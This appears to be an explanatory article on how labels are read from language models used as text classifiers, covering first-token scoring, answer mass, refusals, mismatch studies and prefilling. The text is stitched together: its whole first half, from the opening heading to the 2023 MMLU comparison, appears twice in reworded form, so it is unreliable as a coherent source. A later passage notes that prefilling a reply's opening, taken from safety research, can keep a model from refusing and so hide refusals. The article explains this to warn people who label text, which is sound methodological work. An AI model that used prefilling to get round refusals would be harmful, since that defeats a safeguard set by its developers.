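# Refusals and first-token errors when language models are used as classifiers

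## How does a language model turn a text into a label?

Text classification means assigning each text one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a film review might be labelled positive or negative, a post hateful or benign, and a message to a bank as being about a lost card or a late transfer. The older way to do this at scale is to train a dedicated model on examples labelled by hand. Many researchers and companies now describe the labels to a large language model in plain words and ask it to choose one. This is called zero-shot classification when the prompt contains no labelled examples. Small dedicated models often still do better, as Cook and Song (2026) acknowledge in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, but the gap is narrowing, and a language model needs no retraining when the list of labels changes.

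A language model produces text, so the user needs a rule for converting its output into a label that can be entered in a table. Several rules are common, and each ignores part of what the model computes.

### Tokens, and what comes first in a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. Given the tokens of a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a 2023 post by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes how these probabilities are used to generate text. The software picks a token, often the most probable one, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

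Inside the model each token t has a raw score z(t), and its probability is

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists, compares this to logistic regression. A logistic regression weighs a handful of predictors, mostly chosen by hand, and returns the probability of an outcome. A language model weighs thousands of features that it computes from the text, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Those probabilities add up to 1 across the whole vocabulary, so "hateful" and "benign" share the total with everything else that could open a reply, including "The" and a line break.

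Chat models work the same way, but their input follows a set format. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, a chat template turns the conversation into a single token sequence in which control tokens mark whose turn it is. For many models, the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the first token of the reply comes directly after it. If the user omits the marker, the model may continue the user's message instead, and the probabilities at that position are then of little use for determining the label. This format also makes prefilling possible, where the user writes the opening words of the reply and the model continues from them, so that the next token should be the label.

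How a chat model tends to begin its reply depends on how its developers tuned it. They start with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on pairs of instructions and good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes it further towards replies that people prefer. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) collected tuned models' replies to 1,000 prompts and checked how highly the untuned version ranked each token the tuned model chose. With Meta's Llama-2-7b and its chat version, the base model ranked the chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The differences were largest early in the reply, and many were matters of style, involving tokens such as "Thank", "Hello" and "Of course", or cautious ones such as "sorry", "cannot"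 and "apolog", the first piece of an apology. This hardly matters in a chat, but anyone who reads a label off the first token is relying on the position where tuning has altered the model most.

Later models also begin their refusals in recognisable ways. *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and inspecting dialogue systems, reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct starts most of its refusals with "I", while its replies to harmless requests start in many ways (the most likely first token, "Here", has an average probability of 0.26). *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examined replies by the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 11,000 prompts and found that about 88% of refusals began with "I can't". The probability of that opening separated refused from answered prompts imperfectly, with an AUROC of 0.764 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The token "I" alone does not identify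 a refusal, because it can also begin an answer such as "I believe the answer is A".

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so the label comes later in the output and the "first token" that matters is the first token of the answer. In the format that OpenAI (2025) documents for its open gpt-oss models, the output starts with a formatting marker for the type of message, followed by the reasoning and then the answer in a separate final message. *System1-Arena* (2026), which tests models on quick decisions, therefore reads gpt-oss's labels after the reasoning message. Other researchers switch the reasoning off or put an empty reasoning block in the prompt.

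### Four ways to read the label

In first-token scoring, the user takes the model's probabilities for the first token of an answer, without having it write one, and picks the most probable label token (a token that stands for or begins a permitted label). *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common method for multiple-choice tests, where the label tokens are A, B, C and D. The method is also built into released products. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes a model for ranking search results whose relevance score compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot classification, applies the same comparison. First-token scoring needs only one pass of the model per text and gives the user a graded score as well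 as a label. It discards the probability of every other token and whatever the model would have written next.

Reading a label from token probabilities involves small choices. *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026) adds the probability of "Yes" to that of "yes", since both mean the same. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), which compares eight ways of getting closed survey answers from language models, likewise adds up the probabilities of the different tokens that could begin a candidate's name. It also points out that many providers return only the most probable tokens, 20 in OpenAI's case, so a label can be missing from the list. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the moral values in them, uses the labels 0 and 1 and assigns the chosen label a probability of 1.0 whenever the other is not in the top 20, so some of that certainty comes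 from the limit on the list's length.

Many labels are longer than one token. In the Llama models that *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) uses, SUPPORTS consists of "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and REFUTES of "REF" and "UTES". Scoring the whole label string means multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

p(label) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

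Scoring whole labels can produce a different winner than scoring only their first tokens. For example, "S" might have probability 0.50 but continue as SUPPORTS only 60% of the time, while "REF" has probability 0.40 and almost always continues as REFUTES. SUPPORTS then wins on the first token, but REFUTES wins on the whole label, with nearly 0.40 against 0.30. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* reports that such reversals are rare. First-token scoring cannot separate labels that begin with the same token, such as "very positive" and "very negative" on the sentiment scale Cook and Song use.

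Whole-string scoring tends to penalize long labels, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1. Some researchers compensate by dividing the logarithm of the score by the number of tokens. Cook and Song propose counting only the tokens at which the permitted labels diverge. Either way, the method discards every string that is not on the list, including paraphrases of a label and refusals.

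Text reading extracts the label from the model's written reply. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes the simplest version, which searches the reply for the expected word or phrase, and a tidier one, which asks the model for a JSON object, a small machine-readable record, with the label in its only field. When searching, Cook and Song look for the longest labels first so that "very positive" does not count as "positive". Anyone who checks the text can see a refusal. But text reading gives no probability for the label, so the user cannot tell whether it won narrowly or easily and has no score on which to set a threshold. Text reading is sometimes the only option. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that its evaluations moved from token probabilities to generated text because many providers' interfaces,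 including the one for Claude 3, did not supply probabilities.

Constrained decoding also lets the model write, but at each step the software removes every token that would break a required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It is one way to enforce structured output, meaning replies in a fixed machine-readable format. Asking for the format in the prompt is weaker; OpenAI warns that this influences gpt-oss without guaranteeing compliance. When the format permits only the labels, every completed reply is a valid label. The method discards whatever the model would have written instead, and the output normally carries no sign that anything is gone. (Over several tokens the removals can also change which label wins, which is a separate problem.)

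In 2023, the method used to read a model's answer could change its score a lot. Hugging Face ran three versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on the same models. Meta's Llama-65B scored 0.636 when the software compared the probabilities of the answer letters, 0.637 when it checked the generated letter, and 0.488 when it scored the full answer strings. With the last method, Llama fell behind Falcon-40B, a model it had beaten with the other two. When Cook and Song tested eleven more recent open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the method rarely made a significant difference to accuracy, although replacing full labels with single-token identifiers lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average. Scores from token probabilities separated right labels from wrong ones much better (AUROC 0.74–0.77) than repeated sampling or the model's own stated confidence (0.57–0.66). I would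 not assume these results hold for sensitive material.

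## How does a language model turn a text into a label?

Text classification means assigning each text one of a fixed set of labels. The labels might be positive or negative for a film review, hateful or benign for a post, and lost card or late transfer for a message to a bank. The older way to do this at scale is to train a dedicated model on hand-labelled examples. Many researchers and companies now describe the labels to a large language model in plain words and ask it to choose one. This is called zero-shot classification when the prompt contains no labelled examples. Cook and Song (2026) acknowledge in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* that small dedicated models often still do better. But the gap is narrowing, and a language model needs no retraining when the list of labels changes.

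A language model produces text, so the user needs a rule for turning its output into a label that can be entered in a table. Several rules are in common use, and each ignores part of what the model computes.

### Tokens, and what comes first in a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. Given the tokens of a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a 2023 post by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes how software generates text from these probabilities. The software picks a token, often the most probable one, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

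Inside the model each token t has a raw score z(t), and its probability is

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for researchers in the social sciences and humanities, compares this to logistic regression. A logistic regression weighs a handful of predictors and returns the probability of an outcome. A language model weighs thousands of features that it computes from the text, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Those probabilities add up to 1 across the whole vocabulary, so "hateful" and "benign" share the total with everything else that could open a reply, including "The" and a line break.

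Chat models work the same way, but their input follows a set format. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, a chat template turns the conversation into one token sequence in which control tokens mark whose turn it is. For many models, the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the first token of the reply comes directly after it. Without the marker, the model may continue the user's message, and the probabilities at that position then provide little information about the label. This format also lets the user prefill the reply, which means writing its opening words so that the model's next token should be the label.

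How a chat model tends to begin its replies depends on how its developers tuned it. They start with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on pairs of instructions and good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes it further towards replies that people prefer. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured what this changes. They had tuned models reply to 1,000 prompts and checked how highly the untuned version ranked each token chosen. With Meta's Llama-2-7b and its chat version, the base model ranked the chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The differences were largest early in the reply, and many were matters of style, such as "Thank", "Hello" and "Of course", or the more cautious "sorry", "cannot" and "apolog"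 (the first piece of an apology). Anyone who reads a label off the first token is therefore relying on the part of the reply that tuning changes most.

Refusals by later models also have recognisable openings. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct starts most of its refusals with "I", while its replies to harmless requests start in many ways (the most likely first token, "Here", has an average probability of 0.26). *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examined replies by the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 11,000 prompts and found that about 88% of refusals began with "I can't". The probability of that opening only partly separated refused from answered prompts, with an AUROC of 0.764 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). "I" alone doesn't identify a refusal, because it can also begin an answer such as "I believe the answer is A".

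Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so the "first token" that matters is the first token of the answer, which comes later in the output. In the format that OpenAI (2025) documents for its open gpt-oss models, the output starts with a formatting token that marks the type of message, followed by the reasoning and then a separate final message with the answer. *System1-Arena* (2026), which tests which decisions models can make without deliberation, therefore reads gpt-oss's labels after the reasoning message. Other researchers switch the reasoning off or put an empty reasoning block in the prompt.

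### Four ways to read the label

In first-token scoring, the user takes the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer, compares only the label tokens (those that stand for or begin a permitted label) and picks the most probable. The model does not write a reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common method for multiple-choice tests, where the label tokens are A, B, C and D. Released models also rely on it. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes a model for ranking search results whose relevance score compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, and *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot classification, makes the same comparison. The method needs only one pass of the model and gives a graded score as well as a label. It discards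 the probability of every other token and whatever the model would have written next.

Small choices affect the probability a label receives. *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026) adds the probability of "Yes" to that of "yes", because both mean the same. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), which compares eight ways of getting closed survey answers from language models, adds up the probabilities of the different tokens that could begin a candidate's name. It also points out that many providers return only the most probable tokens, 20 in OpenAI's case, so a label can be missing from the list. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the moral values in them, uses the labels 0 and 1 and gives the chosen label a probability of 1.0 whenever the other is not in the top 20, so some of that certainty comes from the length of the list.

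Many labels are longer than one token. In the Llama models behind *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), SUPPORTS consists of "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and REFUTES of "REF" and "UTES". Scoring the whole label string means multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

p(label) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

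Scoring whole labels can produce a different winner than scoring only their first tokens. If "S" has probability 0.50 but continues as SUPPORTS only 60% of the time, the whole label gets 0.30. If "REF" has probability 0.40 and almost always continues as REFUTES, that label gets nearly 0.40 and wins. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* reports that such reversals are rare. First-token scoring cannot distinguish labels that begin with the same token, such as "very positive" and "very negative" on the sentiment scale Cook and Song use.

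Whole-string scoring tends to penalize long labels, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1. To compensate, some researchers divide the logarithm of the score by the number of tokens. Cook and Song propose counting only the tokens at which the permitted labels diverge. Even with these corrections, the method discards every string that is not on the list of labels, including paraphrases and refusals.

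Text reading extracts the label from the model's written reply. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes the simplest version, which searches the reply for the expected word or phrase, and a tidier one, which asks the model for a JSON object, a small machine-readable record, with the label in its only field. Cook and Song search for the longest labels first, so that "very positive" does not count as "positive". A refusal stays visible in the text, but the probability is lost, so a label that barely won looks the same as one that won easily, and the user has no score on which to set a threshold. Text reading is sometimes the only option. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that its evaluations moved from token probabilities to generated text because many providers' interfaces, including the one for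 Claude 3, did not supply probabilities.

Constrained decoding also lets the model write, but at each step the software removes every token that would break a required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It is one way to enforce structured output, meaning replies in a fixed machine-readable format. Asking for the format in the prompt is weaker; OpenAI warns that this influences gpt-oss without guaranteeing compliance. When the format permits only the labels, every completed reply is a valid label. The method discards whatever the model would have written instead, and the output normally carries no sign that anything is gone. (Over several tokens the removals can also change which label wins, which is a separate problem.)

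In 2023, a model's score could depend heavily on how the software read its answer. Hugging Face ran three versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on the same models. Meta's Llama-65B scored 0.636 when the software compared the probabilities of the letters, 0.637 when it checked the generated letter, and 0.488 when it scored the full answer strings. It beat Falcon-40B on the first two versions but fell behind it on the third. Cook and Song found that the method rarely made a significant difference to accuracy across eleven recent open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, although replacing full labels with single-token identifiers lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average. Their findings may not carry over to sensitive material, because their five datasets cover bank queries, requests to an assistant, newsgroup topics, film reviews and factual claims, and little of this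 would lead a model to refuse.

### Answer mass and the rescaled score

The probabilities of the permitted labels rarely add up to 1, so users who want a score usually rescale them. Let p(l) be the probability of label l at the position where the user reads it. The answer mass M is the sum over all permitted labels, and the rescaled score of a label y is its share of that sum:

M = Σ p(l), q(y) = p(y) / M.

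Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, proposed M as a measure of how much probability a model places on the listed answers. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, write the rescaled score in terms of the raw scores, as exp(z(y)) divided by the sum of exp(z(l)) over the labels alone. The sum over the full vocabulary cancels when p(y) is divided by M, so the rescaled score contains no information about the other tokens.

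Suppose "benign" has probability 0.693 and "hateful" 0.297. Then M is 0.99 and the rescaled score for benign is 0.70. If the probabilities are instead 0.007 and 0.003, M is 0.01, but the rescaled score for benign is still 0.70. The rescaled score therefore doesn't show whether the model was almost certain to begin with a label or almost certain to begin with something else.

Badhe and colleagues call this loss renormalization bias and blame it for much of the overconfidence of zero-shot classifiers. In one example, an online comment that human raters gave an average toxicity of 0.60 received a rescaled score of 0.906. Their remedy adds back the probability of tokens close in meaning to each label. For Qwen-3-1.7B on a set of emotion labels, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.574 to about 0.07. They tested only two small models. The remedy would presumably still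 leave out the probability of the "I" that opens a refusal, because "I" is not close in meaning to a label such as "benign" or "hateful".

A low M does not always make the label wrong. Wiegreffe and colleagues show that the missing probability cannot change the winner as long as

1 − M < p(top label) − p(runner-up).

If the top label has a probability of 0.55 and the runner-up has 0.35, the total probability on the listed labels, M, is 0.90. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, adding it would raise the runner-up to only 0.45. When the probabilities are for first tokens and the top label's lead over the runner-up is larger than 1 − M, the top label is also more probable than any token outside the list, including one that begins a refusal.

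### A refusal that comes out as "benign"

Take a post that a user wants to label hateful or benign, and suppose the model gives these probabilities for the first token:

| First token | Probability | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| "I" (opening a refusal) | 0.70 | none |
| "benign" | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 | none |
| "hateful" | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| All others | 0.03 | none |

The answer mass is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, and the rescaled score for benign is 0.12 / 0.17 = 0.71. First-token scoring therefore labels the post benign with what looks like moderate confidence. But the most likely reply is a refusal, whose opening is almost six times as probable as "benign".

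The label is unreliable even if we ignore the refusal. The missing probability is 0.83 and the gap between the labels is only 0.07, so the condition above fails. If every reply that opens with "Sure" went on to call the post hateful, the hateful label would total 0.15 and overtake benign at 0.12.

Other methods of getting a label for the same post give different results. Constrained decoding that takes the likeliest permitted token excludes "I" and "Sure" and outputs "benign", this time without a number that might make the user suspicious. Reading the generated text shows the refusal, which a careful user records as missing. A careless search for the label words could do worse, because a refusal such as "I can't help with hateful content" contains a permitted label, and the search would label the post hateful.

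### Four different failures

In this example the refusal does most of the damage, but three other failures can spoil a label, and they call for different remedies.

The first token may not be a label, since a model can open with a word like "Sure" and give a good answer a few words later. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, attribute part of the disagreement between labels read from the first token and labels read from the text to such openings. The label probabilities can still be informative in these cases. Cappelletti and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first token was a valid option on only 9.5% of MMLU questions, yet comparing the probabilities of the option letters alone gave 63.1% accuracy.

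A label token may also appear without standing for the label. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. Answer mass doesn't detect this error, because it includes the probability of the misleading "A".

Another source of error is the label prior, the model's preference for a label token regardless of the text. A model can put 0.99 of its probability on the permitted labels and still favour "A" or "benign" whatever the post contains. Each reply looks valid, so the error shows only across many texts or when the user changes the order or names of the labels.

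A refusal contains no label, so any label the user extracts from it is an artefact of the method used to read the reply. With a blocked response, the provider's filter stops the request, and the user receives an error or an empty reply instead of the model's text.

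## How often does the first token disagree with the answer the model writes?

Most later work on this question starts from *My Answer is C*, in which Wang and colleagues compared first-token answers with written answers in six chat models from 2023: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They used questions from the MMLU exam and 414 questions on public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions. For each question, they recorded which option letter had the highest first-token probability and which option the model chose in its written reply. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two differ.

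They tried each question ten times with the options in different orders, and on the opinion questions they used four instructions. The loosest was to select one of the options. The next was to give only a single letter, and a stricter one was to start the answer with a single letter. The last included a made-up sample question that ended in "Answer: C". They trained a separate model to identify the choice in a written reply, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 99% of test replies.

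### Mismatches on opinion and exam questions

Llama 2's mismatch rate on the opinion questions fell from 66.2% for the 7B model to 13.3% for the 70B model. Mistral models generally had lower rates. Stricter wording reduced mismatches for every model except Mistral-7B v0.2 but did not eliminate them.

Refusals explain a large part of the disagreement. The survey options included "Refused", and the researchers counted a reply as a refusal if the model picked that option or declined in its own words, for example by writing that it had no personal opinions. Llama-2-7b refused most often, at 51.4%, while the 70B model refused less than 10% of the time. A refusal caused a mismatch when first-token scoring picked a letter other than the one for "Refused", which it often did. An earlier study of the same survey questions left the letter for "Refused" out of the scoring and reported few refusals.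 Many mismatches also came from replies that answered the question after an opening such as "Sure!".

For five of the six models, the template with a sample question and answer led to more mismatches than the instruction to start with a letter. After a template ending in "Answer: C", first-token scoring of Llama-2-70b chose "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% after the strict instruction, while the written answers were spread more evenly. When the researchers changed the sample to "Answer: A/B/C", both the first-token choices and the written answers moved towards A and B. Adding a sample answer to tidy up a classifier's output may therefore influence the label as well as the format.

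Exam questions have right answers, so they also show what the mismatches cost. These are the MMLU results with the instruction to give only a single letter:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, written reply | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13b | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-70b | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
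| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

First-token scoring understated the accuracy of all six models, especially the two smaller Llama models. For Mistral-7B v0.1, the first token and the written answer disagreed on about one question in seven, but accuracy changed by only 0.8 points because nearly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Similarly, when a user labels a corpus, the share of posts labeled hateful may barely differ between the two methods even if many individual posts change label.

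### Which reading is more stable?

A mismatch does not show which of the two answers deserves more trust. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, approached this by making changes to MMLU questions that should not affect the answer. They introduced typos, scrambled letters, swapped words or reordered the options, and tested Mistral-7B v0.2, the two smaller Llama 2 models and Google's Gemma-7B. For changes to the wording, they made four versions of each question and took the majority answer over five option orders for each version. They then measured how much the answers varied with the entropy

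H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a),

where P(a) is the share of versions that produced answer a. If all four versions give the same answer, H is 0. If three agree and one differs, H is 0.81.

For Gemma and both Llama models, written answers were more stable than first-token answers under every change. When the researchers swapped words, Llama-2-7b's average entropy was 0.55 for first-token answers and 0.32 for written ones. Reordering the options raised these to 1.04 and 0.68. Adding three options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know") changed up to nearly 70% of the Llama and Gemma models' first-token answers, but far fewer of their written ones.

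Part of the problem was that Llama 2 always began with a space token, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". The researchers therefore also tried reading the answer from the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

For Mistral-7B, reading the text was slightly less stable than scoring the first token, with an entropy of 0.34 against 0.32 with typos and 0.27 against 0.25 with swapped words. This model usually began its reply with the option letter, which left few chances for first-token errors. Its text could also vary in more ways, because the model could refuse or write that no option was correct. In *My Answer is C*, the exception was Mixtral, the model with the fewest mismatches on MMLU. Its text was less stable than its first token over the ten option orders of the opinion questions,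 with an entropy of 0.68 against 0.52 under the loosest instruction.

Refusals can also make a model's text answers look stable. Llama-2-7b refused all 895 questions in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so its text got a perfect score on a measure of bias towards particular option letters. First-token scoring still assigned an answer to each of those questions. A model that refuses every version of a question also has an entropy of 0. This probably explains some of Llama-2-7b's stability on the opinion questions. With the single-letter instruction, its text had an entropy of 0.38, compared with 0.51 for the more capable 70B model, which refused much less.

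### Misalignment, misinterpretation and prefilling

Cappelletti and colleagues name two of the failures described earlier. First-token misalignment occurs when the most probable token is not a permitted label. First-token misinterpretation occurs when the token matches a label but has a different meaning in the sentence, such as an "A" that is only an article. On the four benchmarks where the researchers checked, misalignment occurred every time for Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-9B, because both models always started with "The".

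Their remedy is prefilling, which doesn't require training the model. By default, the software opens the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and applies first-token scoring to the next token.

The researchers tested eight models on fourteen multiple-choice benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reading, common sense, stories, science and logic. They also tried a simpler fix, adding a prompt instruction to answer only with one of the options. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and, in the last column, the average gain from prefilling across all fourteen benchmarks.

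| Model | First token alone | With added instruction | With prefilling | Average gain from prefilling, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% | +25.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 45.9% | 48.1% | 52.4% | +14.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% | +6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 57.5% | 55.9% | 58.8% | +3.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 66.0% | +3.0 |
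| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | +2.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 62.1% | 57.0% | 63.9% | +1.8 |

Prefilling produced its largest gain on Gemma-2-9B, more than doubling the model's MMLU score, but the added instruction raised the score almost as much. The model could therefore already answer the questions, and its baseline score was low because the original method looked for the answers in the wrong place. The instruction was much less reliable for other models, and it lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's score by 7 points.

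Prefilling lowered accuracy in seven of the 112 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of these losses were tiny, but Qwen-2-7B lost 2.2 points on MC-TACO, a test of reasoning about time, and Zephyr-7B lost the same amount on OpenBookQA, a science benchmark. Gemma-7B's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on Moral Stories, which asks for moral judgements. Averaged over ten different openings, its accuracy was 70.4%, still 7.1 points lower than without prefilling.

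(A few of the published figures seem to be in the wrong rows. On the reading benchmark RACE, Zephyr-7B has 87.3% with the default opening but an average of 73.4% over ten openings that include it, with a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. That is arithmetically impossible, and the figures for Phi-4-14B show the reverse pattern. The same two models appear to have changed places on two other benchmarks. Correcting this would shift their average gains by less than a point.)

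Even with prefilling, the next token may not be a label. On MMLU, prefilling raised the share of questions where the most probable token was a valid option from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% for Phi-4-14B. For Ministral-8B on Social IQa, a test of social common sense, the share fell from 94.3% to 71.5%. The accuracy figures above don't show this, because they are based only on comparisons among the option letters.

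The evidence on misinterpretation is less direct. The researchers reasoned that a letter meant as an answer should have a predictable continuation, so they counted how many different tokens followed a valid first token and divided that count by the percentage of first tokens that were valid. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, this ratio fell from 4.38 to 0.05 with prefilling. Multiplying the ratio by that percentage gives about 42 different continuations before prefilling and 5 after, so the improvement is real. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the ratio fell from 0.19 to 0.09 only because more first tokens were valid, while the number of continuations stayed between 5 and 6.

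Prefilling also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The main measure, adaptive calibration error, splits each option's predictions into equal-sized groups by probability and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. It fell in all sixteen comparisons (four models on four benchmarks). For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.206 to 0.129 on MMLU and from 0.444 to 0.252 on OpenBookQA. A second measure, the Brier score, averages the squared differences between predicted probabilities and outcomes. It improved in most cases but got slightly worse in two, including Phi-4-14B on MMLU (36.4 to 36.6, where lower is better).

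### Sensitive items and hidden refusals

These results cover ordinary test questions. Cappelletti and colleagues did not measure refusals, and they list English-only benchmarks and the focus on multiple choice among the limits of their work. It is therefore an open question whether prefilling gives good labels for hateful posts, descriptions of violence or political opinions.

Their own data give some reason for caution, because the wording of the opening mattered far more for moral judgements than for exam questions. Across the ten openings, the standard deviation of accuracy on MMLU was less than 1 point for every model, but on Moral Stories it ranged from 2.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 9.0 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. A user who labels sensitive text with one fixed opening would not notice this variation.

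A more basic problem, for a user who wants to measure what the model would do, is that the technique can hide refusals. The researchers took it from safety research, where it was known that writing the opening of a model's response can keep the model from refusing. For the post in the earlier example, "I", opening a refusal, had a probability of 0.70, and the two labels had an answer mass of 0.17. After the opening "The label is:", "I" is no longer a natural continuation, and the model might give "benign" 0.69 and "hateful" 0.30. The answer mass is now 0.99, so the post looks like any other that the model labelled without difficulty.

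The prefilled label could still be correct, since a model may be able to classify a post that it declines to discuss. But the model may also fall back on a default label when the opening forces it to continue, and the probabilities alone can't distinguish these cases. A direct test would use texts with trusted human labels and compare the accuracy of prefilled labels on texts the model refuses in free text with their accuracy on the rest. Until this has been tested for the model and material being used, it seems safer to also run the model once without the opening and store any refusal next to the prefilled label.

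### Newer models

The mismatch rates above come from models several generations old. Recent work suggests that the problem now depends more on the details of the set-up. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. The model got 77.2% when it wrote its answer in the chat format and 75.2% when the prompt also contained five worked examples. Comparing the likelihoods of the choices after a plain prompt with five examples gave 75.8%. But comparing the option letters at the first position after the chat template gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

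Three of these methods agree to within 2 points, and one of them uses probabilities, so reading probabilities does not in itself ruin the score. The score depends on whether the answer belongs at the position the software reads. This fits Cook and Song's finding that the choice of method rarely mattered for recent models on everyday material. Verma also compared written answers with first-position scoring on two other models and found gaps of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B, but did not isolate the cause. For Qwen3, one plausible contributor to the gap is that the model can open its reply with reasoning instead of a letter.

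Newer models can also strongly prefer one opening token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers forced models to start with less likely tokens, the share of correct solutions changed comparatively little, so the preference had little to do with getting the answer right. These were not classification prompts, but if a model has a similar preference for a non-label token when asked for a label, first-token scoring has to compare the labels using the very small probability that remains.

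Some evaluators have responded by scoring written answers instead of probabilities. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which presents a training corpus for science and mathematics, has models write a full answer. A second model then extracts the final choice, with separate codes for replies with no clear answer or several conflicting ones. Others use both methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open models by the likelihood of each answer string and closed models by their written answers, because the closed models' probabilities are not accessible. A score gap between an open and a closed model on such a benchmark may partly reflect the difference in method.

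### Evidence from simulated surveys

The broadest recent comparison uses simulated surveys, in which a model answers as a described person would and researchers check its answers against real survey data. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million such answers with ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, using four surveys of political attitudes in the United States and Germany. They scored the answers with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each answer option equally, however many people chose it.

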